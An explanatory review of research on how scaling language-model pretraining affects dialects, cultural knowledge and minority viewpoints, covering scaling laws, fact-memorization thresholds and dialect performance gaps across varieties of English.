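# Does scaling pretraining data wash out or entrench minority perspectives?

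## What minority perspectives are in a training corpus, and how their fate is measured

A large language model learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text called a corpus. Most of that text comes from the web, where some dialects, cultures and opinions fill far more pages than others. For the purposes of training, a minority perspective is a dialect, a body of cultural knowledge or a viewpoint that makes up a small share of the training text, whatever its share of the population. Nigerian English, for example, can have tens of millions of speakers and still be a minority perspective in a corpus of mostly American pages.

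Researchers disagree about how the enormous growth of models and corpora affects rare material. More text might wash it out, as the majority's ways of writing and thinking displace it in the model's output, or entrench it by giving the model enough examples to learn it properly. The answer depends largely on the kind of material and on what researchers measure.

### Dialects, cultural knowledge and viewpoints

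Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025), in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, define a variety of language as a population of texts distinguished by factors outside the language itself. The social background of the people who produced the texts defines a dialect, the setting defines a register (such as legal prose or text messages), and the time defines a period. A corpus is a sample from some variety, even if nobody chose that variety and the sample represents it badly. African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, and Nigerian English are both dialects in this sense. Much of the research on AAL relies on tweets, so it measures the dialect within a single register.

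Cultural knowledge consists of facts, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of how to test multilingual models, distinguishes two kinds. Region-anchored knowledge, such as the year of Nigeria's independence, concerns one place but is documented worldwide. Region-embedded knowledge, such as how musicians tune a local lute or what goes into a village soup, is recorded by one linguistic or cultural community and few others, and a model can usually learn it only from native-language or specialized regional sources.

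Questions about viewpoints have no fixed answer, so it would make little sense to mark a model's answer as an error. One can instead compare the model's opinion distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, with survey results. If a survey asks whether the state should keep the death penalty and 30 percent of respondents say no, one can check whether the model's probability for "no" is near 30 percent, near the figure for a particular group, or near zero.

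A model can do well on one of these and badly on another because each depends on the training text in a different way. Text in related dialects helps a model learn a dialect. Most words and constructions of AAL, for example, also occur in standard American English, so a model learns a good deal of AAL from standard text. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023), a study of machine translation and speech recognition, found that the best predictor of performance on a poorly documented dialect was its closeness to a well-documented one, regardless of how many speakers it had or how wealthy they were.

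That help has limits, because recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing evidently does not guarantee performing equally well on both. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared tweets in AAL with human rewrites in standard English. A model built to compare meanings gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.92, versus 0.41 for unrelated texts. But language models of every family and size tested did worse on reasoning problems written in AAL than on the same problems in standard English.

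A model cannot infer the soup's ingredients from any amount of text about French cooking, or from fluency in the local language. *MSQA* (2026), a question-answering benchmark with natively written questions, includes a small experiment on French whose results are consistent with regional text adding cultural knowledge beyond fluency. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that a few places account for most place mentions in cultural content, in both pretraining and fine-tuning data. It predicts that facts about other places will be doubly hard to learn, because they are rarely mentioned and will often appear in rare languages. The imbalance also occurs in a widely used language like Spanish, where text about Spain dominates and the Spanish-speaking countries of the Americas get less space.

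Minority opinions, by contrast, often appear in standard English. A model may be able to set out the case against the death penalty at length but almost never give that side as its answer when a user asks for one.

### From web page to model

Suppose a cook in Ibadan posts the soup recipe, in Nigerian English, on a small blog. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, has to find the post. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such crawls. Filters then discard spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages with banned words. Often a quality classifier, a model that scores pages by how closely they resemble text chosen as good, also removes the low scorers. Deduplication then removes exact, near or semantic copies. If the recipe appeared on five sites, this step may leave only one copy.

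Developers then set the mixture weights, the shares of training tokens that come from each source, language or domain. Pretraining on this mixture produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on instructions and human preferences produces a post-trained model, the kind of assistant most people use. This last stage can change the dialect the model answers in and the opinions it tends to express, even though the pretraining data stays the same, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

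### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

During pretraining the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these penalties over a text of T tokens is the next-token loss:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and lower is better.

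Both measures divide by the number of tokens, and that number depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers do not cut all dialects alike. In Yang's example, a tokenizer might keep "building" whole and cut "buildin'" into three pieces; across the tokenizers tested, AAL took on average 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, a benchmark covering 546 domains of English and code, therefore use bits per byte wherever tokenizers differ. This measure divides the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, B, which no tokenizer can alter:

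bits per byte = −Σ ln p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens) / (B × ln 2)

A 40-byte sentence with a total penalty of 28 has a perplexity of 16.4 if it is split into 10 tokens and 7.4 if it is split into 14, although the model has predicted it equally well. Either way, it scores 1.01 bits per byte.

Even bits per byte can mislead. Magnusson and colleagues observed that short posts score worse than long threads because they give the model less context, so a gap between tweets and essays is weak evidence about dialect. They also found that 5 percent of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss. Because common words dominate the average, it hardly changes when a model learns the name of a rare dish, so researchers test cultural knowledge by asking questions and counting correct answers.

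As training grows, error usually falls along a power law, E = αF^(−β). Here F is the amount of parameters, data or computation, α sets the starting level, and β sets how fast the error falls. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) gives a well-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, with separate terms for a model's parameters (N, the adjustable numbers inside it) and its training tokens (D):

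excess loss = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

A and B are constants (B no longer stands for bytes), and "excess" means above the floor set by the unpredictability of language. Doubling the parameters cuts the first term by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the second by about 18 percent.

The formula comes from models trained on a single pass over text without duplicates, where more tokens means more unique documents. But a developer can also double the tokens by training on the same documents twice, which adds nothing new to the corpus. "Scale" can thus mean more parameters, which give the model more capacity to store its training data; more tokens, which give it more training; or more unique documents, the only one of the three that can add something the corpus lacked.

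A single curve for all text also hides unequal progress. When Magnusson and colleagues compared models of different sizes, every domain improved with more parameters, but within a typical source the fastest domain improved about twice as fast as the slowest. Training on more tokens did not improve every domain. Of two models trained only on filtered Common Crawl text, one got worse on 65 domains as training went on and the other on 43.

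*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how quickly a language model improves with more data from two properties of the corpus: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. If dialects differ in these properties, models should improve on them at different rates even with equal amounts of text. This is an extrapolation, since the paper's experiments used children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

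### Four things that can happen to rare material

First, the model may never learn the material, because it is too rare or a filter removed it. *Paloma* contains an extreme example, though not a cultural one. A model trained on C4, a filtered web corpus, had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers in their raw typesetting code, but only 14 on an overlapping collection of papers in another format. The likely cause is C4's cleaning rules, which stripped out almost everything that looked like code.

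The model may instead learn the minority material, narrowing the gap with the majority, or the gap may persist while predictions improve for both groups. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported the second outcome for Gopher, a family of DeepMind models whose predictions improved at about the same rate on tweets in African American-aligned and white-aligned English.

The remaining possibility is that the majority pattern becomes more dominant. A model might answer AAL in standard English, or describe a famous soup when asked about an obscure one. On the death penalty question, a model that always gives its most likely answer turns a 70–30 split into 100–0. These changes may not show up in the loss, because the model may still predict minority text well, so detecting them requires examining the model's own output.

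Whether a gap has narrowed also depends on the arithmetic. With invented figures, in bits per byte:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Minority text | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Absolute gap (difference) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Relative gap (ratio) | 1.20 | 1.30 |

Error has fallen for both groups, and the difference between them has shrunk by a quarter. But the error on minority text, which was 20 percent higher than on the reference text, is now 30 percent higher. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, prefer to measure the ratio of the two errors, partly because small differences in loss can mean large differences in usefulness once models are big. By that measure, Nigerian English fell further behind US English as training compute grew. However, the ratio can look alarming even when both errors are tiny.

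### What larger crawls might be expected to do

One hope is that a larger crawl will capture more of the long tail, the many topics that each appear rarely. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) describe "long-tail cultural concepts that require a substantial data size to become salient." Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04 percent of the web, so a crawl of 10 billion examples would contain at most 4 million in Telugu, and a crawl of 100 billion at most 40 million. The paper's models learn from images with captions. With the same amount of computation, a model trained once on 100 billion different examples was better at identifying where photographs of household life came from than one trained ten times on 10 billion examples.

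In the section "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity," *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces text from writer to corpus and finds that each stage favors the people whom the previous stage favored. Young people and residents of developed countries write a disproportionate share of the web. Harassment drives some other writers away; the paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts.

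Crawls then favor well-linked sites. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Older people who blog about ageism attract fewer links, so a crawler is less likely to find their blogs. Finally, filters that use a list of banned words can remove LGBTQ people's own sites along with pornography. On this account, a crawl ten times as large mostly collects more text from the same skewed population.

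Bender and colleagues also worry that models can fall behind as social views change, a problem they call value-lock. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors revised articles on earlier shootings. A model trained before such a change keeps the older framing until someone retrains it, which is expensive.

Bender and colleagues trained no models for this argument. Their evidence concerns what enters a corpus, and it supports the claim that size is not enough, which is weaker than the claim that size does harm. It is also compatible with much of the hopeful view, which is based on the number of examples, while the critics focus on their share of the corpus. If Telugu stays at 0.04 percent, a crawl ten times larger contains ten times as many Telugu examples. If a model needs only enough examples of something to learn it, the larger crawl would help it learn Telugu. But if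 rare text has to compete with common text for the model's capacity, the share matters too, and the extra examples may help less than expected.

Grieve and colleagues turn the dispute into a testable hypothesis that more training text keeps helping as long as it also adds sociolinguistic diversity. The comparison they call especially clear evidence is weak. GPT-3 outperformed GPT-J, an open model with a similar architecture and presumably a less carefully curated corpus, but GPT-3 also had almost thirty times as many parameters.

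*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) raises a more basic problem. People use the metric in a scaling law to judge a model's quality, which nobody observes directly for a given population. The metric is a proxy computed on a sample of people or their texts. Larger samples include more communities, which may want incompatible things from a model, so the risk that one metric misjudges quality for some of them rises with the size of the data.

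This differs from the usual complaint that a system scores worse for one group than for another, which assumes that both groups would accept the score. One speaker of AAL might want a chatbot to reply in AAL, while another might want it to understand AAL but never imitate it. A drop in bits per byte cannot count as an improvement for both. Diaz and Madaio run no experiment in which one community's own measure rises with scale while another's falls. The closest evidence they cite is a study of the LAION image datasets by Birhane and colleagues, who found that models trained on the larger dataset were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. Magnusson and colleagues accept the warning for their own benchmark, cautioning that a better fit to a community's text need not mean progress in the skills its writers value.

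## How a model of limited size divides its capacity between common and rare text

To learn something rare, a model may need to see a certain number of examples, or the examples may need to make up a certain share of the training text. Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of facts, where researchers can count how often a fact appears in a corpus and then ask the model about it.

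### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched trivia questions to the training documents that could have taught a model the answers. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question and about another quarter contained part of it. Accuracy still rose steadily with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25 percent of questions right when they had about 10 matched documents and more than 55 percent when they had about 10,000.

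People who could see the background text did best on the rarer questions, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the whole C4 corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few, so the original model had learned very little from those few documents.

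Accuracy improved only slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the trend line reached human accuracy only at more than 10^18 parameters (the paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller). Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more varied data to help much either. They compared five corpora that different teams had collected in different ways, and the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

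In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a test based on 14,000 facts from the public database Wikidata. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the web mentions each subject. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Increasing model size mostly improved answers about well-known subjects. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can reliably learn somewhat less popular facts, but that no practical size would be enough for much rarer ones.

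Models seldom left the rare questions unanswered. When asked for the color of something obscure, they often answered "red," a common answer to questions about color. A user may therefore get the majority's answer when a model has not learned a rare fact.

### How much a model can store

One explanation for these results is that models run out of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models only on biographies of invented people. They drew each detail at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information a model had to store to answer correctly. A birth month, for example, is one of twelve equally likely values, so it takes about 3.6 bits. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but a GPT-2-style model stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared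 100 times.

Other methods give similar results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper on estimating model sizes from factual knowledge, summarizes the range as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The upper estimate of about 3.6 comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025), which found that once a model is full, the total it memorizes stays constant as the dataset grows, so it memorizes less about each document. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that capacity for facts grows in proportion to model size.

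These figures, which come from models trained only on facts, suggest that a model can have room for rare facts too. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But when they added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures per fact. At 1,000 exposures, it fell only 1.3-fold. Starting each useful text with a special token, similar to a website's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

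### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, replaced the junk with ordinary web text and found that repeating a fact could completely fail to teach it. They invented people and randomly assigned each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so that nothing else in the corpus could help a model guess these details. They reordered and reworded each biography's sentences every time it appeared. The rest of the mixture was mainly FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of filtered web pages. The models followed the design of Pythia, an open model family, and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested them with prompts such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and accepted only the exact answer.

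A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies had an accuracy of 0.4 percent, no better than guessing, when biographies made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of its training tokens. Accuracy was 0.8 percent at a 25 percent share, then rose quickly to 7 percent at a 30 percent share, 40 percent at a 40 percent share and 58 percent at a 45 percent share. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a 30 percent share and reached 80 percent accuracy at a 40 percent share. When the share was fixed and the model grew, accuracy also stayed close to zero up to a critical size, then climbed above 60 percent. This critical size was larger for smaller shares.

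Accuracy stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained the models for longer. They kept the share at 20 percent and trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They trained the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long, until it had seen each biography about 200 times.

The models were also large enough to store every biography. Five random details amount to about 45 bits per person, so 320,000 people require roughly 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could store 140 million bits, so the biographies would have taken up only about a tenth of its capacity.

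Small trial runs are therefore a poor guide to which data is worth including. A developer who tested the biographies on the 70-million-parameter model at a 20 percent share would conclude that they were useless, even though a larger model might learn most of them from the same mixture.

### Why there is a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the result with a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the items worth most for the space they take. Training optimizes only a model's average loss, so a perfectly trained model would use each unit of capacity where it reduced that loss most.

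Consider the web text first. Suppose the loss on it falls as a power law in the capacity M that the model spends on it:

web loss = C + A/M^α

C is the floor, A is a constant, and α is now the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. One more unit of capacity lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1), the steepness of the curve at M. This benefit shrinks as M grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns.

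If a fact comes up with frequency f in the whole mixture, storing one more bit of the answer saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, which lowers the model's average loss by f. Unlike the benefit from web text, this benefit per bit does not shrink as the model stores more facts of the same frequency.

A model that has spent everything on web text should switch to facts only if a bit spent on facts saves more. When facts make up a small part of the mixture, that means:

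f > αA/M^(α+1)

The right-hand side is the threshold frequency, which scales as 1/M^(α+1). If facts appear less often than this, the model does best by using every bit for web text, and it stores no facts even if it has room for all of them. Above the threshold, each additional bit goes to facts until the model has stored them all, which is why accuracy jumps.

The frequency f is a share of the training text, so neither a longer run on the same mixture nor a larger crawl with the same proportions changes it. In this theory, only more parameters, of the three kinds of scale, lower the threshold. More tokens or more unique documents help only if they make the fact a larger part of the mixture, or if the model was already above the threshold and had not finished learning.

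The theory describes a perfectly trained model, and real training falls short of that. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data, repetition did restore most of the lost capacity. The difference may come from the competing text, since ordinary web pages contain patterns that a small model can keep using to lower its loss for a very long time.

### How fast the threshold falls

To test the predicted exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of widely varying frequency and made them 1 percent of the mixture. For each model size, they looked for the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80 percent. They measured α at about 0.283 on the web text alone, which predicts that this threshold frequency falls with model size M as 1/M^1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152.

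A model ten times larger therefore has a threshold about 14 times lower by the observed exponent (10^1.152) and 19 times lower by the predicted one (10^1.283). Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needed a fact to appear 10,000 times in a corpus. With 10 billion parameters it would need roughly 520 to 700 appearances in the same corpus, and with 100 billion, 27 to 50. The starting figure is invented, but the ratios show that the threshold falls faster than the model grows, which is why growth can matter so much for rare facts.

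Gu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in published models, using PopQA. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could recall less popular facts. The relationship roughly followed a power law, though its slope differed between families, and it fits any single model only loosely. When they used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

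### Dropping some facts to save others

Raising the share of text that contains the rare facts would be the simplest remedy, but it leaves fewer tokens for everything else. Training the 410-million-parameter model on 30 percent biographies lowered its average score on five general tests by 2.1 points, and the model still learned almost no biographies. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make each fact appear more often without raising the share of biographies.

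One was to throw some of the people away at random. With fewer people in the same number of tokens, each remaining person comes up more often. The biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture in every row:

| Share of people kept | People in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 50% | 640,000 | 37.5% |
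| 25% | 320,000 | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to count the people removed from the training data as failures. If so, the model in the last row learned roughly nine in ten facts about the people left in its training data, and the model with 720,000 people learned roughly seven in ten.

When the training text included all 1.28 million invented people, the model memorized practically none of them. To get it to memorize most of 720,000, Gu and colleagues had to remove the other 560,000 from the text. It hardly matters which invented people are removed, but a developer who wants a model to learn about small communities would face an uncomfortable choice. If the biographies were village histories, someone would have to choose which villages to leave out, or leave them out at random.

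The other remedy keeps everybody but states facts about them in a shorter form. Gu and colleagues supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with lines that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines added 10 percent to the biographies' length, a 410-million-parameter model learned four times as many birth dates, the same gain as from discarding half of the people. When they added 30 percent, it learned 20 times as many. But the researchers tested only birth dates, which the short lines included. The equivalent for a soup recipe would list the ingredients but leave out the cook's Nigerian English and the story of who makes the soup and when.

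*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) uses the model's own training loss to choose which data to drop, limiting the number of facts and evening out how often the remaining ones appear. On Wikipedia text, a 110-million-parameter model trained this way memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did without the selection, matching a model ten times its size trained on all the data. Evening out frequencies harms rare facts less than random removal does, because it frees some of the space by removing repetitions of common facts. Limiting the number of facts still requires dropping some of them.

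Other methods reduce the competition for capacity. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) adds banks of parameters to a model, and training updates most of them only for particular kinds of content, so text about common subjects is less likely to overwrite what the model has learned about rare ones. A model can also look facts up. Mallen and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter model a relevant Wikipedia paragraph with each question, and it beat unaided GPT-3 on the least popular questions. This works only if someone has written the page and the search finds it.

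### Evidence from larger and newer models

In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, biographies made up 10 to 45 percent of the tokens, while Telugu makes up less than 0.04 percent of the web. The experiments are more realistic than this comparison suggests, because the theory depends on the frequency of each fact, and the biographies' share was divided among hundreds of thousands of people. In the longest run, each person came up about once every 160 million tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would mention each person more than 60,000 times, far more often than it is likely to mention most village soups. The 70-million-parameter model needed more than that, but it was tiny by current standards.

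Chan, Huang and colleagues found a threshold at much smaller shares in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). They trained 163-million-parameter models on web text and added sentences saying which of two countries was larger. The models never learned to compare countries when these sentences made up 0.01 percent of the training data, but did at 0.1 percent. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country had appeared more often. In the source corpus, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Making the countries equally frequent weakened this tendency and sped up learning, although selecting documents to balance the counts also changed the topics of the text.

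Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on ordinary text without the added sentences. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned the country comparison, but the 13-billion and 32-billion models did. This fits the idea that a larger model can learn from a weaker signal, though the task covers only a couple of hundred countries and territories and requires the model to learn a rule as well as facts.

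For the largest models, the early forecasts were too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving them the text preceding each fact and checking whether they could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts with far fewer than 10^18 parameters. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85 percent of the facts, while the one with 27 billion failed to store 23 percent.

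Models could not always recall the facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited. It could answer ordinary questions about 85 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63 percent of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. So for the strongest models, rare Wikipedia facts are now at a disadvantage mostly in recall rather than storage, and increasing model size helps less with recall.

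Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Even its least visited pages are about subjects that somebody thought deserved an encyclopedia article, and developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia in training. Knowledge that survives only on local blogs could still be too rare for any current model to have learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that accuracy on obscure facts still rose closely in step with the logarithm of parameter count across 93 open models, so model size still matters for rare knowledge.

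Other work suggests that a frequency threshold is too simple for real corpora. Using *LMEnt*, a set of tools for tracing facts through training, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. The outcome may also depend on when a fact first appears and whether the text names a person or only refers to them indirectly. Gu and colleagues themselves expect more gradual transitions in real data, because some facts are harder to learn than others. If each fact has its own threshold, average accuracy across thousands of facts will rise smoothly, as it did for Kandpal and colleagues.

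Rare knowledge may also be hard to add later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on documents with updated facts. The models learned some facts about frequently mentioned subjects, then lost them. They learned little about rarely mentioned subjects, and for several of these, no model learned the updated facts. In one long run, perplexity fell and then leveled off while factual recall collapsed, so a developer who tracked only the loss would have missed the problem.

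### Why dialects differ from isolated facts

Gu and colleagues' derivation assumes that the facts and the web text share no information. This is reasonable for invented biographies, because the web text doesn't help a model predict where Gracie Tessa Howell was born, but it is wrong for a dialect like AAL. AAL overlaps so much with standard American English that a model needs much less additional capacity to learn it.

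The patterns that a model of limited size retains are often rules. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) distinguishes transferable rules from atomic facts, and Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, similarly model the syntax of sentences separately from the long tail of knowledge they express. In African American Language (AAL), for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly. The same construction occurs with thousands of verbs and subjects, and every example helps a model learn it. Its frequency in the training text is therefore the total number of those sentences, whereas a birth date is only as frequent as the few sentences that mention it.

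Learning a rule can also have a threshold. When Gu and colleagues mixed simple mathematical tasks into web text, accuracy again stayed near zero until the model was large enough or the tasks made up enough of the data. But once a model had learned the rule, it could apply it to new cases. A 70-million-parameter model trained on fewer than 3,500 different examples could find the largest of 30 numbers about 60 percent of the time in lists it had never seen. Biographies don't generalize this way, because learning one person's birthplace doesn't help a model predict another's.

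A model should therefore learn a dialect's grammar more easily than equally rare facts, and more gradually, one construction after another. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used dialect text. Knowing the standard variety helps little with local slang and the names of people and places, so a model probably has to store these one at a time, much as it stores the biographies.

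## How performance gaps between dialects change with scale

As models have grown, the performance gap between the standard language and several dialects has not closed, and for some dialects it has widened, even though dialects overlap so much with the standard language.

### The gap in Gopher's predictions

In 2021, DeepMind tested its Gopher models on two collections of tweets, one aligned with African American Language (AAL) and one white-aligned. Predictions improved at about the same rate on both as the models grew more than 6,000-fold, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. At every size, the model had a higher perplexity on the AAL-aligned tweets, meaning it predicted them less well.

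The two collections contain different tweets, so part of the gap may reflect differences in topic. Every model was evaluated on the same tweets, so how the gap changes with scale is more informative than its size. But the gap can widen slowly even when the two curves seem to fall together on a plot.

### Relative scaling laws

Diaz and Madaio asked what scaling laws would look like if researchers fitted them separately to data from different communities. Held and colleagues did something close to this for countries, with a measure that can pick up slow drift. They assume that error on each variety of English follows the usual power law, E = αF^(−β), where F is the amount of training computation. Dividing one variety's curve by another's gives the relative gap:

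G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^Δβ

The baseline is US English, and the treatment is any other variety, such as Nigerian English. The constant γ is the treatment's α divided by the baseline's and sets the initial gap. The exponent Δβ is the baseline's β minus the treatment's and sets how the gap changes with scale. If Δβ is positive, error falls faster on US English and the relative gap widens. If it is negative, the relative gap narrows. If it is zero, the relative gap stays the same because both errors fall by the same percentage as computation grows.

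Separating γ from Δβ helps because a starting gap can have causes that have little to do with scale. For instance, some texts are harder for any model to predict because they contain more names.

If computation is measured in units of 10^18 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training), γ is the error ratio at that budget. Suppose γ is 1.04, meaning error is 4 percent higher on Nigerian English than on US English, and Δβ is 0.0035. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the ratio by 10^0.0035, or about 1.008. After two such increases, the ratio is 1.04 × 1.008² ≈ 1.057. After eight, at 10^26 FLOPs, it is about 1.11.

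The 4 percent is invented, but the slope matches the steepest that Held and colleagues reported for Nigeria. A small exponent can matter when scaling from a laboratory experiment to a commercial model if the trend continues, though it may well not. By the same arithmetic, if a variety starts 2 percent behind US English and gains 0.5 percent with each tenfold increase, models would predict it better than US English after about four increases.

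### English from ten countries

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline is a filtered and deduplicated web crawl, and Nemotron-CC combines web pages with machine-made rephrasings. Training budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. At each budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens, and kept the combination of size and token count with the lowest loss. Both parameters and tokens therefore increase along the resulting curves.

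For test material they turned to the International Corpus of English (ICE), which linguists assembled by the same sampling plan in each country. It has about a million words per variety, in 500 texts of some 2,000 words each. Held and colleagues used only the written texts, because the spoken part of the US collection is unavailable. They reported these changes for four of the varieties, with ranges that cover the three corpora:

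| Variety | Relative gap with US English, per tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percent |
| Singapore | changes by 0 to 0.1 percent |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 percent |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 percent |

Error fell on every variety, so a Nigerian writer would get better predictions from a larger model. An American writer would gain more.

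Because the slopes differ, the ranking of varieties depends on the size of the experiment. Among models trained on CommonPile, Singaporean English starts slightly behind Nigerian English and overtakes it at about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. A developer who tested only small models might have chosen the wrong variety to work on. The paper also reports that Nigerian English is three points behind at 10^20 FLOPs, which seems too large a gap so soon after the crossing, given the gentle slopes, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

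Growth did even out performance across academic subjects. On MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, the smallest CommonPile models were 29 percent worse at the humanities than at science and mathematics. By 10^20 FLOPs the difference was within 5 percent. Performance also converged in models trained on the web-based corpora, though less completely for the humanities. However, MMLU's questions are all in standard English and mostly concern subjects documented worldwide.

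The varieties that kept up with US English came from countries that had more English speakers online when linguists collected the ICE texts. Across ten countries, the correlation between that population and the slope was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the corpus. A tenfold larger population was associated with a slope about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better. The starting gaps were not clearly related to population. Held and colleagues see this as support for Rolf and colleagues' 2021 hypothesis that a group's share of the training data mainly affects how fast error falls for that group.

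Population is a proxy for that share, because nobody counted how much Nigerian or Sri Lankan text the three corpora contain. With only ten countries, the pattern could also have other explanations, such as how closely a variety resembles US English. Training data also doesn't always predict dialect gaps this well. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* found that its effect on translation and speech recognition was significant but inconsistent across models and languages.

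ICE texts from different countries also differ in content. For example, a Nigerian news report mentions Nigerian towns and politicians. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models handle nine varieties of English, removed giveaways such as "Sydney" and "naira" (Nigeria's currency) before using ICE to test dialect recognition. Held and colleagues scored whole texts, so some of the widening may come from local names and institutions that the models had not learned.

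### More parameters or more tokens

Held and colleagues then varied parameters and tokens one at a time. When they enlarged the model from roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters on a fixed number of training tokens, the relative gaps shifted much as they had in the main experiment. (The paper's text gives this number as 10 billion tokens, while a figure caption gives about 500 million.) When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens, all the varieties improved together, and their gaps with US English stayed almost exactly parallel.

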